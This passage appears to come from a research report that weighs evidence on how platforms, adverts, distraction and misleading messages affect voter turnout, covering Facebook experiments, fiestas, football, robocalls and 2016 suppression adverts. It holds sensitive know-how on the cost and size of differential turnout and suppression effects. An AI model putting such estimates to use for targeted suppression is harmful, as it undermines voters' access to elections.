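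An average effect of zero is compatible with differential turnout. Among voters whose support scores leaned toward Biden, the adverts raised turnout by 0.4 points (standard error 0.2). Among those who leaned toward Trump, they lowered it by 0.3 points (standard error 0.3). The first result is borderline, and the second is well within what chance would produce, so the adverts may not have kept any Trump leaners at home. The gap between the groups was 0.7 points, with an interval from zero to 1.4. The researchers had planned to compare registered Democrats with registered Republicans, but they had no party registration for 72% of the voters, so they also used support scores. Because the result is borderline and the comparison wasn't in the original plan, it is only weak evidence that adverts can cause differential turnout. That makes it a fair basis for a high case, but not for the central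 estimate.

Even if the estimate is correct, the extra votes were expensive. The programme cost about $5.20 per targeted voter, so targeting 100,000 Biden leaners would cost about $520,000, and a 0.4-point rise in turnout would add 400 voters. These people had Trump support scores between 30 and 40. If about 35% of the extra voters chose Trump, he would gain 140 votes and Biden 260, a net gain for Biden of 120 votes at about $4,300 each. Adverts attacking Trump may well have brought out mostly Biden supporters, but even if all 400 voted for Biden, each vote would cost $1,300. These figures count only the effect on turnout. Acronym was mainly trying to change minds, and the experiment had no data on whom people voted for.

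That gap in the data also leaves the cause unclear. Aggarwal and colleagues suggest that the adverts might have lowered some Trump leaners' opinion of Trump, so that they abstained, or might have made them less keen to vote without changing their opinion of him.

The gap between the groups was larger in early voting, at 1.0 points in Biden's favour, but among people who voted in person it was 0.3 points the other way. The researchers call this finding exploratory. Early-vote counts would have been misleading, as they were for the texts that only persuaded people to vote sooner.

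Aggarwal and colleagues also consider it implausible that the $150,000 Russia spent on Facebook adverts in 2016 changed turnout enough to affect the result.

### Taking the adverts away

Another way to measure the effect of political adverts is to remove them all. For *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues replaced political adverts with non-political ones for randomly chosen users during the six weeks before the 2020 election. The experiment involved 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. It was part of a collaboration with Meta in which the academics had the final say over the analysis and Meta couldn't block publication. Facebook users in the control group saw political adverts 132 times on average over the six weeks.

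The researchers found no detectable effect on turnout, but both of their estimates are compatible with effects several times larger than that of a text message. According to voter files, turnout was 0.9 points lower among Facebook users who saw the usual adverts than among those who saw none, with an interval of −3.2 to +1.3. Survey responses gave an estimate in the opposite direction, a 1.2-point increase, which also wasn't significant.

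The intervals rule out that removing adverts raised self-reported turnout by more than 0.69 percentage points, but they leave room for a fall of up to about 2.6 points on Facebook. The article's text gives the limit as "0.0069 percentage points", but the supplement that Allcott and colleagues published with it records turnout as 0 or 1, so 0.0069 is a share, equal to 0.69 percentage points.

The results by party are even less precise. The voter-file estimate was −1.6 points for Democrats (interval −4.4 to +1.2) and +0.2 points for Republicans (−3.3 to +3.8). The experiment therefore can't rule out a difference between the parties large enough to decide a close state.

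Allcott and colleagues calculate that an extra $1,000 of Facebook adverts aimed at a party's own supporters produced at most 8.7 additional voters, or one for every $115. That figure is the top of the confidence interval, and the central estimate was slightly below zero. Cold texts cost $86 to $128 per extra voter in general elections, so the adverts could have been about as cost-effective, but probably not much more so.

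That ceiling depends on which adverts count as presidential. The figure of 8.7 voters per $1,000 uses a broad definition based on an advert's text. A narrower definition, based on financial ties to the campaigns, counts less spending and so raises the limit to about 24 voters per $1,000, or one for every $42. A Cato Institute summary of the research gives only the 8.7 figure, which readers could mistake for a hard limit.

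### Why a reminder from the platform may work better

Most of the adverts in the 2020 study weren't meant to get people to vote. Among Facebook users, 46% of presidential ad impressions were for fundraising, 26% were for persuasion and 17% were for collecting users' details. Facebook's banner was mostly about voting, and it appeared on the one day when people could act on it straight away.

The banner also had features that no advertiser could buy. It sat at the top of the feed and showed users which of their friends had voted. If Bond and colleagues are right about the friends' faces, the second feature accounts for most of the banner's effect. Advertisers have lists of names but lack the platform's data on who talks to whom. The message also came from a company that appeared nonpartisan, and trials of letters suggest that nonpartisan appeals raise turnout more than partisan ones.

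When one campaign buys adverts, its opponent can buy them too, and both pay for each showing. But nobody can outbid the platform for the top of its own feed. If the platform shows a reminder only to one side's supporters, the other side has no equivalent space in which to respond.

These are good reasons to expect a difference, but the experiments don't prove one. The 2012 interval for the banner and posts, 0.03 to 0.44, overlaps with the interval for Acronym's adverts, −0.30 to 0.17. The reminder experiments are also more than a decade old. Users have since seen voting notices in many elections and may have stopped paying attention to them.

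### Leaving the platform altogether

The broadest of the 2020 experiments took people off the platform entirely. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They paid a random 27% of them $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election. The control group got $25 to stay off for one week, so the groups differed for about five weeks. Most people complied, and daily use in the deactivation group fell by about 83% relative to the control group.

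Deactivation made people less politically active, mainly because they posted about politics and signed petitions online less often. Deactivating either platform had no significant effect on turnout, and the intervals rule out changes of more than about 1.6 points in either direction. The estimate from voting records was also close to zero.

Deactivating Facebook lowered net votes for Trump by 2.6 per hundred people, a result that fell just short of the researchers' threshold for significance. They note that this could happen if 1.3% of Trump voters switched to Biden or if 2.6% of them stayed home. A platform could raise turnout on one side and lower it on the other without changing total turnout, so total turnout alone can't show whether it affected who voted.

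The participants were also unusual. Meta invited 10.6 million people to the Facebook study, and those who took part were willing to give up the site for $150. The feed may most affect people who would refuse that offer.

### How much the null results rule out

The experiments differ greatly in how small an effect they could have detected. The last column below applies the 2.8 rule to each study's standard error, calculated from its interval where necessary. All effects are in percentage points.

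| Experiment | Effect on turnout | 95% interval | Smallest detectable effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook social message, 2010 | +0.39 | 0.06 to 0.72 | 0.5 |
| Facebook banner and posts, 2012 | +0.24 | 0.03 to 0.44 | 0.3 |
| Seeing Acronym's adverts, 2020 | −0.06 | −0.30 to 0.17 | 0.3 |
| Seeing all political adverts on Facebook, 2020 (voter files) | −0.9 | −3.2 to 1.3 | 3.2 |
| Deactivating Facebook or Instagram, 2020 | Near zero | About −1.6 to 1.6 | About 2 |

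The advert-removal and deactivation experiments would both have missed an effect as large as that of the 2012 reminder, or even one five times as large. They are good evidence that Facebook was not moving average turnout by five or ten points in 2020, but they provide very little evidence about whether it moved turnout by a quarter of a point.

A larger sample wouldn't solve the whole problem, because removing content tests only the content that was there. In 2020 the feed held adverts from both parties, friends' posts, voting information and a lot of entertainment. Some of this probably encouraged people to vote and some of it took up their time, and nobody had arranged the mixture to change turnout. If these effects roughly cancel out, removing all the content would barely change turnout, but a company could still change it by keeping one kind of content and dropping the other. It could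 also show one kind to Democrats and the other to Republicans.

People who left Facebook spent more time on Instagram, YouTube and similar apps, which replaced about a quarter of the time they usually spent on Facebook's app. Many of their friends were still on the site, whereas changing the feed for everyone would reach people and their friends at the same time. Studies of the arrival of television and broadband come closer to that situation, because whole areas got access together.

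A direct test would randomly vary how the platform ranks posts, with some versions designed to raise turnout, and then check voter files to see who voted. It would need about a million matched users in each group to detect an effect of 0.2 percentage points. Only the platform could run this experiment, and it could do so without telling anyone.

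## Estimating the effect of distraction

Distraction is the hardest of the five kinds of conduct to estimate. Researchers have run hundreds of randomized trials of messages that ask people to vote, but there is no large published trial of keeping people from voting by entertaining them or taking up their time. An ethics board would be unlikely to approve one. The estimate therefore has to come from natural experiments with football schedules, saints' days and time-zone borders, which left some people busier or more tired than others at election time.

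The nearest thing to an exception is a 2009 study by Condon, described in Anthony Fowler's doctoral dissertation, that randomly assigned some American elementary schools to a programme to get parents more involved in school life. Parents in the programme were less likely to vote than other parents. However, because of how the study recruited people, they were already poorer and less likely to vote when it began, so the programme may not have caused the difference.

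Entertainment can also raise turnout. J-PAL's *The Effect of Election Day Festivals on Voter Turnout* describes a randomized trial of festivals in 14 parts of the United States, and Fowler puts the effect of such festivals at several percentage points. The festivals took place near the polling place on Election Day, so people who came for the music could easily vote. Entertainment meant to lower turnout would have to draw people away from the polls.

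### Monday Night Football

American general elections fall on a Tuesday, the day after the National Football League's televised Monday night game. In a *Journal of Politics* article (abstract reprinted on Election Law Blog), Matthew Potoski and Robert Urbatsch compared turnout in general elections from 1970 to 2014 with how attractive the game was the night before. A game was more attractive if it was a prominent and competitive match-up, or if the teams were local or high-scoring.

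Raising the quality of a game from the 25th to the 75th percentile lowered turnout by 2 to 8 percentage points.

Measuring the quality of the game was better than measuring its audience, because an exciting election can draw viewers away from football. Front Office Sports reported that the league's ratings fell 8% in the 2016 season, mostly before the election. Comparing turnout with ratings could therefore have linked smaller audiences to higher turnout even if football had no effect on voting.

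Potoski and Urbatsch also report two results that fit their explanation. The effect was somewhat weaker among people more interested in politics, who would presumably vote whatever was on television. The quality of the game also had no such relationship with other political behaviour that took place before it. This second result is a placebo test, because a Monday game can't change what people did the week before. A relationship there would have meant that something else was behind the result.

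Even so, 8 percentage points is very hard to believe. It's about as large as the effect of the Michigan letter that showed people their neighbours' voting records. Turnout among eligible voters in the 11 presidential elections of the period ranged from about 52% to 62%. If the difference between a fairly dull game and a fairly good one changed turnout by 8 points, the football schedule could account for most of that range.

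The period also includes only 23 general elections. Interest in the teams varies from place to place, which adds some information, but a game's national appeal has only one value per election. A few dull games that happened to fall in high-turnout years could produce much of the result.

It's also unclear how a game on Monday would stop someone from voting on Tuesday. *Entertainment as crime prevention* (Copus and Laqueur, 2019) found that crime in Chicago was about 15% lower while the Chicago Bears played on Monday night. It found little evidence of change in the hours before or after the game, or the next day. Voting differs from crime, but this suggests that a game mostly changes what people do while it is on. If so, any effect on turnout would have to come from a late night or from something viewers skipped on Monday evening, such as looking up their polling place.

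An earlier football result is a further reason for caution. A 2010 study found that a college team's win in the 10 days before an election gave the incumbent's party a small boost in the team's home county. *Study: Football doesn't affect voting patterns after all* (2015) reports that a later analysis concluded this was a statistical fluke. The 2010 finding concerned whom people voted for rather than whether they voted, but it came from the same kind of comparison.

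### Saint's day fiestas

A study from Mexico has far more observations. Most Mexican parishes hold a large festival around the feast day of their patron saint, often the biggest social event of the year. In *Social Capital and Voter Turnout*, Atkinson and Fowler (2012) studied how turnout changes when the festival falls near a federal election. They expected to learn whether bringing a community together makes people more likely to vote, and according to Fowler, none of the colleagues who heard about the design predicted that turnout would fall.

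One study covered 325 municipalities with a single Catholic church across seven elections from 1991 to 2009. In each election, 52 to 54 of these municipalities had their saint's day within two weeks of the vote. Their turnout was 3.5 percentage points lower than in the others, with a standard error of 1.0.

That comparison assumes that towns with summer fiestas are otherwise like the rest. This assumption has decent support, since the feast day is usually the date the saint died. *Religious Festivals and Economic Development* also reports that festival dates were chosen early in the towns' history, after the Spanish conquest. But Fowler found small differences between the groups in earnings, party support and government employment.

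Mexico voted in mid-August in 1991 and 1994 and in early July from 1997 on, which allowed a second comparison that doesn't depend on the towns being alike. After the change, about 50 towns with August fiestas no longer had them near the election, and about 50 with fiestas in late June or early July now did. Comparing each town with itself over time gave an effect of −2.5 points, with an interval of about −4.7 to −0.3.

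The two estimates differ partly because the August towns kept voting at low rates after the election moved. Fowler suggests that voting is a habit, so people who miss one election are more likely to miss the next. If so, the 2.5-point estimate is too small. But the same pattern would appear if the August towns had always had low turnout for some other reason, in which case the 3.5-point estimate is too large. The 2.5-point estimate is the safer starting point.

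The effect was much larger in small places. Fowler estimates that in a community of 400 to 500 people, a nearby fiesta kept one in five residents from voting. This figure shouldn't be taken literally, because the same calculation implies that a fiesta raised turnout by almost 7 points in the largest municipalities. A separate analysis of Monterrey, a big city, found that turnout fell by about 3 points, though this estimate is less precise.

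Distraction does not explain all of this drop in turnout. Fiestas up to two weeks after the election lowered turnout about as much as fiestas before it, which rules out hangovers as the main cause. Preparation could explain the effect of the later fiestas, since priests and church officials reported that it takes from 8 to more than 30 days. But Fowler also suggests that neighbours who talk politics at the fiesta may become less sure of their opinions, or that people who helped to put it on may feel they have already done their duty to the community. An absorbing video feed would do neither, so it should lower turnout less than a fiesta, even if it took up as much time.

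### Tiredness and inconvenience

Other natural experiments study the effect of a small burden on each person's day. Schafer and Holbein (2020), in *When Time Is of the Essence*, compared American counties on either side of a time-zone border. Clocks just east of the border are an hour ahead, so it gets dark an hour later by the clock, but people there don't fully shift their schedules to match. They are 5 percentage points less likely to get seven hours of sleep than people just west of the border.

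Turnout from 1992 to 2014 was 1.5 to 3 points lower on the eastern side of the border. The researchers found no differences at the border in population, house prices or commuting distance. The result also held in Indiana and Kentucky when they compared each county only with itself over time. The gap was wider when it rained and in places where turnout was already low.

This finding fits poorly with the simplest theory of distraction, that people don't vote because something else takes up their time. People on the eastern side replaced some of their sleep with leisure, but still voted less. Schafer and Holbein propose that these people may be too tired, though they call the evidence for this suggestive. If tiredness is the reason, a feed that keeps people up late could reduce turnout more than one that takes the same number of minutes at lunchtime. But the border affects people's sleep all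 year, so the study can't show how one or two late nights would affect turnout.

Studies of the autumn clock change ought to help with that, but they contradict each other about its average effect on turnout. Urbatsch, who co-wrote the football study, found higher turnout when the election came just after people had gained an hour. Pacific Standard's *More Sleep Equals More Voters* gives his estimates as about 2.5 points among registered voters in Indiana, 4.5 points among eligible voters across the states and 2 points in survey data. *Democracy Out of Sync* (2026), a preprint that uses individual voter records and the fact that Arizona doesn't change its clocks, found lower turnout after the change. It attributes part of the fall to earlier sunsets, which leave less daylight after work. Neither result is a good basis for a forecast.

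Simple correlations don't settle the matter either. In a survey of 800 Israelis, *Sleeping politics off* found that people who slept less were more politically engaged, perhaps because those most interested in politics stay up late following it.

Moved polling places are a more useful comparison for targeted distraction, because the inconvenience falls on particular households rather than a whole region. After the 1989 earthquake in San Francisco, the city had to replace a dozen polling places shortly before a municipal election. Glasgow, Oleinikov and Esteban (2021) found that turnout was 2.9 points lower in the affected precincts than in the others (interval 0.6 to 5.1), after allowing for turnout in 1987. Earthquake damage to one building is about as random as such events get, though the number of buildings was small.

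Most of this effect can disappear when people have other ways to vote. *Blocks as geographic discontinuities* (Tomkins, Yao et al., 2021) compared registered voters who lived on the same block but had different polling places in 2016. Those who had to travel farther were 1.6 percentage points less likely to vote in person on Election Day, and those with a new polling place were about 1 point less likely. Both groups largely made up for it by voting early or by post.

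Earlier studies disagree about how many people make this switch. Tomkins and colleagues report that, in the median estimate, a new polling place lowers in-person voting by 2 points. Two of the studies found that about 60% of those put off didn't vote at all, which would make the loss in turnout about 1.2 points. Another found that most voted early instead.

Rain is another small deterrent to voting, but the evidence from it is harder to use. Fowler notes that the effects of weather are small and weaken in close races, where people have more reason to go out in the wet. He estimates that 95.5% of the people whose turnout depended on rain or snow in presidential elections from 1948 to 2000 would have voted Democratic, which is too lopsided to apply to anyone else. His estimate was 57.1% for people who voted in House races only when there was also a presidential contest.

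The second figure is more believable, and it shows that a distraction can favour one party without any targeting, because occasional voters lean one way. The direction of that lean can change, and both parties' supporters have changed a good deal since 2010, when Fowler's data end.

### Television and broadband

Television and the internet took up far more time than any fiesta, and for years, but the record of their effects on turnout is mixed. If time spent on entertainment were enough to lower turnout, both should have lowered it wherever they arrived.

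Television lowered turnout in the United States. *Television and Voter Turnout* (Gentzkow 2006) argues that it drew people away from newspapers because it offered much better entertainment and its political coverage was mainly national. The effect was largest in midterm congressional elections, which newspapers covered extensively but television barely mentioned. People who switched to television therefore knew much less about those races than before.

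Broadband had a similar effect in English local elections. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Voters Care about Tight Races, Not Just the Issues*, a 10% increase in subscriptions was associated with a 3.5% fall in turnout. These are relative changes, so where turnout was 35%, it would fall by about 1.2 percentage points. Turnout fell among young and less educated people but not among people who were well-off, had a degree or were 65 or older. The researchers give an explanation close to Gentzkow's, that the internet crowded out newspapers, radio and television that would have told people about politics. Oliver Falck, Robert Gold and Stephan Heblich also found that broadband lowered turnout in Germany, where it displaced television and increased the time people spent on entertainment.

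In Norway, by contrast, Rune Sørensen found that the arrival of public television raised turnout. In Italy, Filipe Campante, Ruben Durante and Francesco Sobbrio found that broadband lowered turnout in parliamentary elections until 2008, after which the effect reversed as the Five Star Movement, a new party that organized online, began to compete.

These results fit together if a new medium's effect depends on how much politics it contains compared with whatever it replaces. Norway's public broadcaster put news in front of people who had no other channel to watch. American television gave viewers comedies and westerns in place of the local paper. Italian broadband was at first mostly a distraction and later a way to reach people who disliked the existing parties.

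Extra time on an AI-driven feed is therefore a poor measure of harm. An hour of videos that replaces an hour of other videos shouldn't change turnout. The feed lowers turnout only if it displaces something that would have led to a vote, such as local news, a conversation about the election or the trip to the polling place. The television and broadband effects also built up over years as people came to know less about politics, so they are weak evidence of how a change to the feed in the last week of a campaign would affect turnout.

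### From a whole town to one person's feed

No one has measured how a feed deliberately made more absorbing affects turnout. Applying the fiesta result to such a feed means allowing for several differences, most of which make the effect smaller.

A fiesta occupies a whole town at once, so the friend who would have offered a lift is also busy, and nobody at home is talking about the election. When a platform distracts one person, the rest of the household still votes and may ask whether that person is coming. Distracting a whole town would be more like a fiesta, but it would affect both sides' supporters and be easier to notice.

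A feed also takes time mainly from other ways of relaxing, such as watching television, rather than from voting. The closest randomized evidence is the 2020 deactivation experiment, which found no detectable change in turnout. But deactivation removed voting reminders as well as entertainment, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of distraction.

In *World Cup and Academic Performance*, Cabrera (2026) uses football tournaments to study university exams, and points out that a burst of leisure affects tasks with a fixed time differently from tasks people can postpone. Voting used to have a fixed time, but in many places it is now closer to a task people can postpone. Where people can vote early or by post, a distraction on election day can't affect the turnout of those who have already voted. The clock-change and polling-place studies both found smaller effects where voting was more convenient.

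People with three weeks to return a ballot can still put it off every evening and miss the deadline. A distraction that lasted the whole voting period could affect them too, so early voting protects less well against a long distraction than against one that lasts a day.

The published results are probably also too large. A researcher can check turnout against matches, festivals, concerts and storms, and the comparison with a striking result is the most likely to be published. The large Swedish text message trial found less than half the average effect of earlier trials. Natural experiments are harder to preregister than trials and give researchers more choices about what to compare, so their results could easily be inflated by as much.

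### A range to use in forecasts

The figures below estimate how much turnout would fall among registered voters if a platform made their feeds unusually absorbing in the days before an election. They are based on the 2.5-point fiesta estimate, reduced to account for the differences above.

| Step | Central | Stress test | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fall in turnout when a fiesta is near the election | 2.5 points | 2.5 points | Measured in Mexico |
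| Share left after allowing for inflated results | 1/2 | All | Assumed, with some support from text trials |
| Strength of a personal feed relative to a fiesta | 1/5 | 2/5 | Assumed |
| Share of likely voters who haven't voted yet | 1/2 | All | Assumed, but officials can supply it for a real election |
| Fall in turnout among people targeted | About 0.1 points | 1.0 point | Calculated |

The low estimate is zero, because the feed might take time only from other leisure, or people might vote a few hours later than they had planned.

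The weakest step is the assumption that a feed distracts people one-fifth as much as a fiesta, which is a judgement because no study has compared the two. At one-tenth, the central estimate would be 0.06 points. At two-fifths it would be 0.25, about the same size as the effect of a text message but in the opposite direction. Anyone who uses the 0.1 in a forecast should call it an assumption and also show the results for 0.06 and 0.25.

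The stress-test figure is meant to show how bad things could get, not to predict what will happen. It is close to the 1.2-point loss that the older polling-place studies imply, so using it assumes that an absorbing feed is about as much of an obstacle as having to find a new polling place when there are few other ways to vote. That seems unlikely for most people, but less so for someone who only half intended to vote and spends most evenings on the app. There is no good reason to use the 8 points from the football study, even as a worst case.

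A platform could measure the effect of distraction, rather than rely on these assumptions, without trying to keep anyone from voting. It could switch off entertainment notifications and autoplay on election day for randomly chosen users and compare their turnout with that of other users. At 50% turnout, detecting an effect of 1 percentage point would take about 39,000 matched voters in each group, and detecting an effect of 0.1 points would take about 3.9 million in each.

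## Judging the evidence on messages meant to keep people at home

Messages that discourage or mislead voters have identifiable wording and delivery times, which should make them easier to study than distraction. But researchers can't ethically send them to random voters in a real election. The main estimates instead compare people or places that happened to get such messages with others that didn't. These estimates are far larger than the effects found in randomized trials of texts and adverts, and much of the difference probably comes from the method.

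### The 2016 Facebook adverts

The most ambitious attempt is *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, by Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026). They recruited Americans from a survey panel and asked them to install a browser tool that works like an ad blocker but copies each advert to the researchers' server instead of hiding it. The tool ran for the six weeks up to Election Day in 2016. About 13,500 people used it, and 10,441 of them also completed a survey about their background and politics.

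After the election, the panel company and a voter-data firm looked these people up in state voter files. They accepted a match only if every identifying detail agreed, and they removed names before returning the records. Someone without a match might have stayed home or voted under a slightly different name, so the researchers used a statistical model to estimate whether the unmatched people voted.

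The researchers then searched the adverts for terms typical of known Russian examples and found 59,771 that they classed as voter suppression. None came from a sponsor that had reported its campaign spending to the federal authorities. The adverts were of four types: calls to boycott the election, false information about voting (the conduct for which US prosecutors charged Douglass Mackey), promotion of third-party candidates, and attacks on a candidate aimed at that candidate's own supporters. Boycott calls were the most common, according to Barncard's *Research shows social media advertising suppresses voting in targeted communities*. The study is therefore mostly about opinions that discourage voting and provides little evidence about false information. Third-party promotion is an odd category to include, since someone who votes for a minor candidate has still voted.

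The adverts went disproportionately to non-white people in the minority counties of battleground states. Minority counties are those where racial and ethnic minorities make up more than half of the voting-age population, and battleground states are those where the 2016 margin was under 5%. Barncard reports that non-white people in these counties got nearly ten times as many of the adverts as white people in white-majority counties elsewhere. The pattern remained after the researchers allowed for income, education and party. This is the strongest part of the study, because the researchers could establish who saw the adverts without having to measure their effects.

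To estimate the effect on turnout, the researchers used entropy balancing. It gives each person who didn't see the adverts a weight, so that the weighted group matches the people who did see them on 35 characteristics, including race, income, party and past voting. If 40% of the people who saw the adverts were non-white but only 20% of those who didn't, non-white people in the second group would be given more weight until their share reached 40%. Of the many sets of weights that could achieve this, the method uses the one that changes the original sample least.

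After balancing, turnout was 65.89% among people who saw the adverts and 67.75% among those who didn't, a difference of 1.86 percentage points. The gap was much wider in the targeted group, for which news reports and summaries give different figures because the article contains two comparisons:

| People who saw the adverts | Comparison group, none of whom saw them | Difference in turnout |
| --- | --- | --- |
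| Everyone | Everyone else, after balancing | −1.86 points |
| Non-white people in minority counties of battleground states | The same kind of people in the same kind of place | −17.3 points |
| Non-white people in minority counties of battleground states | White people in white-majority counties outside the battlegrounds | −14.2 points |

If either figure can be used as the effect of the adverts on the targeted group, it is the 17.3. The 14.2 also includes every other difference between the two populations. Kim and colleagues themselves put the ordinary turnout gap between white and non-white Americans in 2016 at about 12 points, so most of the 14.2 could have existed without any adverts. Petrova (2026), in *Digital voter suppression ads tied to lower election turnout*, describes the 14.2 as a drop relative to "counterparts" who didn't see the messages, which a reader could easily take to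 mean people of the same background.

### Did the adverts cause the difference?

Kim and colleagues argue that their comparison avoids self-selection, because people choose which accounts to follow but an advert reaches them only if someone targets them. This is true, but targeting replaces the user's choice with the advertiser's. An advertiser who wants people to stay home will look for people who are already disillusioned and might have stayed home anyway. Balancing removes this problem only if the 35 characteristics capture whatever the advertiser and Facebook's delivery system used to select people.

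The researchers calculated that a hidden factor was unlikely to explain the result. They also checked whether the 2016 adverts "predicted" turnout in 2012, which the adverts couldn't have affected, and found no such link. That check is sensible, but it is informative only if the researchers left 2012 turnout out of the balancing, since otherwise the two groups would match on it automatically.

Changing the comparison group weakens the result more. People who saw the suppression adverts voted less than people who saw only other political adverts, but the difference wasn't significant. Their turnout also didn't differ significantly from that of people who saw no political adverts. Other political adverts were associated with higher turnout, which the researchers take as a sign that the suppression adverts were different. But campaigns aim ordinary adverts at people they expect to vote, so the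 same pattern would appear if neither kind of advert had any effect.

The panel is also small. Before any statistical adjustment, two equal groups drawn from 10,441 people could usually detect only an effect of about 2.7 points or more. The published result has a standard error of about 0.7 points, which gives an interval of roughly −3.2 to −0.5. A plain comparison of who voted among the 8,548 people in the main analysis would have a standard error of at least 1.0, and a gap of 1.86 points would not be significant. Part of the extra precision may come from adjusting for past voting. Some also likely comes from how the model handled missing turnout. If it filled in probabilities, which vary less than real votes do, the result would look more certain than it is.

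The 17.3-point figure is very hard to believe, because it is more than twice the effect of the strongest Michigan letter. If just one in nine of the people who saw the adverts belonged to the targeted group, a 17.3-point drop in that group would account for the whole average effect, and the adverts would have had no effect on anyone else. The researchers acknowledge that some of their subgroup estimates are imprecise. They also found that, among people in minority counties who hadn't seen the adverts, non-white participants voted at higher rates than white ones, and suggest local turnout drives may be the reason. If so, part of the gap could come from who was within reach of those drives.

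### The 4.7 million lost votes

Kim and colleagues say that the 1.86-point difference amounts to about 4.7 million fewer votes nationally, and Barncard repeats the figure as the number of people the adverts may have kept from voting. Dividing 4.7 million by 0.0186 gives 253 million, roughly the number of adults in the United States. The calculation therefore appears to apply the effect to every adult, including those who never saw the adverts or couldn't legally vote.

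The article's comparison figure supports the same conclusion. It gives Hillary Clinton's 2% lead in the popular vote as 4.9 million votes, but her lead was about 2.9 million. Taking 2% of all adults instead of 2% of the votes cast would produce that error.

The correct calculation multiplies 0.0186 by the number of people who saw the adverts, which the article doesn't state. If a tenth of 250 million adults saw them, the loss would be about 465,000 votes. If half did, it would be about 2.3 million. Both figures still assume the adverts caused the whole difference.

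### Why earlier studies of Russian interference found nothing

Many of the boycott adverts came from the Internet Research Agency, a Russian disinformation operation, and earlier studies of its work found no effect on Americans' attitudes or votes. Kim and colleagues think those studies were poorly suited to finding one, because they covered unpaid posts on Twitter rather than targeted adverts on Facebook, inferred exposure from whom people followed or interacted with, and relied on people's own reports of their views and votes. The studies also averaged over the whole population and over messages that the agency aimed at opposite sides.

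These are fair points. In one of the studies, most of the exposure to the agency's accounts was among Republicans, so it could hardly have detected an effect on Black voters. But the possibility that earlier studies missed an effect doesn't show that there was one. Randomized evidence suggests a much smaller effect. Aggarwal and colleagues showed the average voter hundreds of adverts and found an uncertain fall in turnout of 0.3 points among Trump leaners. By comparison, the 59,771 suppression adverts of 2016 come to about six per surveyed participant. Removing political adverts in 2020 had no detectable effect on turnout, though that experiment could have missed a drop of 1.86 points.

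### Misleading calls in Canada

In Canada's 2011 federal election, voters in some electoral districts got automated calls that falsely said their polling station had moved. Others got harassing calls that pretended to come from a candidate. The calls seem to have targeted supporters of parties opposed to the governing Conservatives. Canadians can vote only at their assigned station, so anyone who believed a false notice would have wasted a trip.

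Comparing turnout in ridings with and without complaints is a poor test of whether the robocalls kept people at home, because anyone trying to suppress votes would pick close races, and close races raise turnout. The average winning margin was 16.3 points in ridings with complaints and 22.8 points elsewhere. Éric Grenier of The Globe and Mail made this comparison and found slightly higher turnout in ridings with complaints, which would suggest that the calls failed. Contrarian's *Harper's bucket defence of illegal robocalls* (2012) attacked his comparison as bad statistics.

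*Does Misinformation Demobilize the Electorate?* (Cornwall and Kessler, 2012) compares polling stations within the same riding. A typical riding has more than 200 stations, some in Conservative neighbourhoods and some in opposition ones. Whatever made a riding close affected all of its stations, so it drops out of the comparison. Between 2008 and 2011, turnout in opposition neighbourhoods fell relative to turnout in Conservative ones across the country. If the calls worked, this relative drop should have been larger in the 27 ridings that the press had listed by late February 2012.

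In the affected ridings, turnout fell more at polling stations where the opposition had more support. The extra fall was 0.051 points for each percentage point of opposition support, so a station where everyone backed the opposition would have lost 5.1 points more than one where nobody did. Opposition parties had about 60% of the vote in these ridings, which gives an average loss of 3 points (0.051 × 60). In a riding with 83,000 registered voters, that is about 2,500 people, with an interval of roughly 1,000 to 4,000.

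There are several reasons to doubt the estimate:

- It depends on the list of ridings. With a longer list of 77 ridings from two weeks later, the average loss falls to about 0.4 points and is no longer significant. Cornwall and Kessler reply that later reports were less reliable. They may be right, since most of the 31,000 complaints came through online forms, according to Maclean's' *By the numbers*.
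- The same pattern existed before the calls. For 2008, the method gives an extra fall of 0.061 per point of opposition support in the same ridings, which is larger than the 2011 figure, though not quite significant. The researchers suggest that the callers chose ridings on the basis of 2008 turnout, and they found no sign that the earlier trend continued.
- The method measures only the difference between opposition and Conservative neighbourhoods. An unusually good Conservative turnout drive in these ridings could produce the same difference without keeping anyone at home. Allowing for Conservative spending left the estimate unchanged, but spending is a rough measure of how good a turnout drive is.

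Cornwall and Kessler also ran the analysis on advance, mobile and absentee votes, which the calls shouldn't have affected, and found no statistically significant effect. This is only weakly reassuring, because the estimate was more than three times as large as the main one and extremely imprecise.

Whether the calls could have lowered turnout by 3 points depends partly on how many people they reached. In a poll taken after the story broke, 4% of Canadians, or about a million people, strongly agreed that they had received a call meant to confuse them about where to vote. If 4% of voters in the 27 ridings got such a call, it would have had to keep three-quarters of them home to lower turnout by 3 points. If all million recipients lived in those ridings, they would be about 44% of registered voters there, and the calls would have had to lower their turnout by 7 points, which is more believable.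 A federal judge later found fraud in six ridings but declined to overturn the results, writing that "the scale of the fraud has to be kept in perspective," according to Global News' *Federal court upholds 2011 election results in robocall ridings*. If the calls reached fewer people than the poll suggests, a 3-point loss would be harder to explain.

### Randomized tests

The only randomized test of false voting information that bears directly on the question took place in a mock election. For *Keeping Out the Vote*, Barton (2012) first asked to run the test in a real student government election, but the university refused to let him "tamper" with the vote. He instead set up an online ballot for students, held alongside Virginia's 2009 election for governor. Everyone who voted in it was entered in a draw for $1,000, which stood in for the sense of duty or interest that leads people to vote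 in a real election.

Barton randomly divided 380 students into four groups of 95. One group got a false message on election day about whether the vote was taking place, one got a warning about such messages a week earlier, one got both, and one got neither:

| Message | Turnout | Students who voted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 11.6% | 11 |
| False message | 6.3% | 6 |
| Warning | 12.6% | 12 |
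| Warning, then false message | 11.6% | 11 |

According to the article's abstract, false information cut turnout by 50%, but that is a difference of only five students. The one-sided p-value was about 0.10, so the result isn't significant by the usual standard. The smallest detectable effect was about 13 points, which is more than the control group's entire turnout. The promising result for the warning depends on the same few students. Students in non-political subjects seemed to respond more strongly to the false message, but splitting such a small sample makes the estimates even less reliable.

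The closest thing to a randomized test of discouragement in a real contest is an experiment by Christian Grose and Carrie Russell during Iowa's 2008 Democratic caucuses, where people vote in front of their neighbours. As Barton describes it, reminding people that their vote would be public wiped out the gain in turnout from reminding them to attend. The Michigan letters raised turnout by revealing whether people had voted, while this message reminded people that others would see how they voted. Because the message was true, it was also far easier to justify than a lie.

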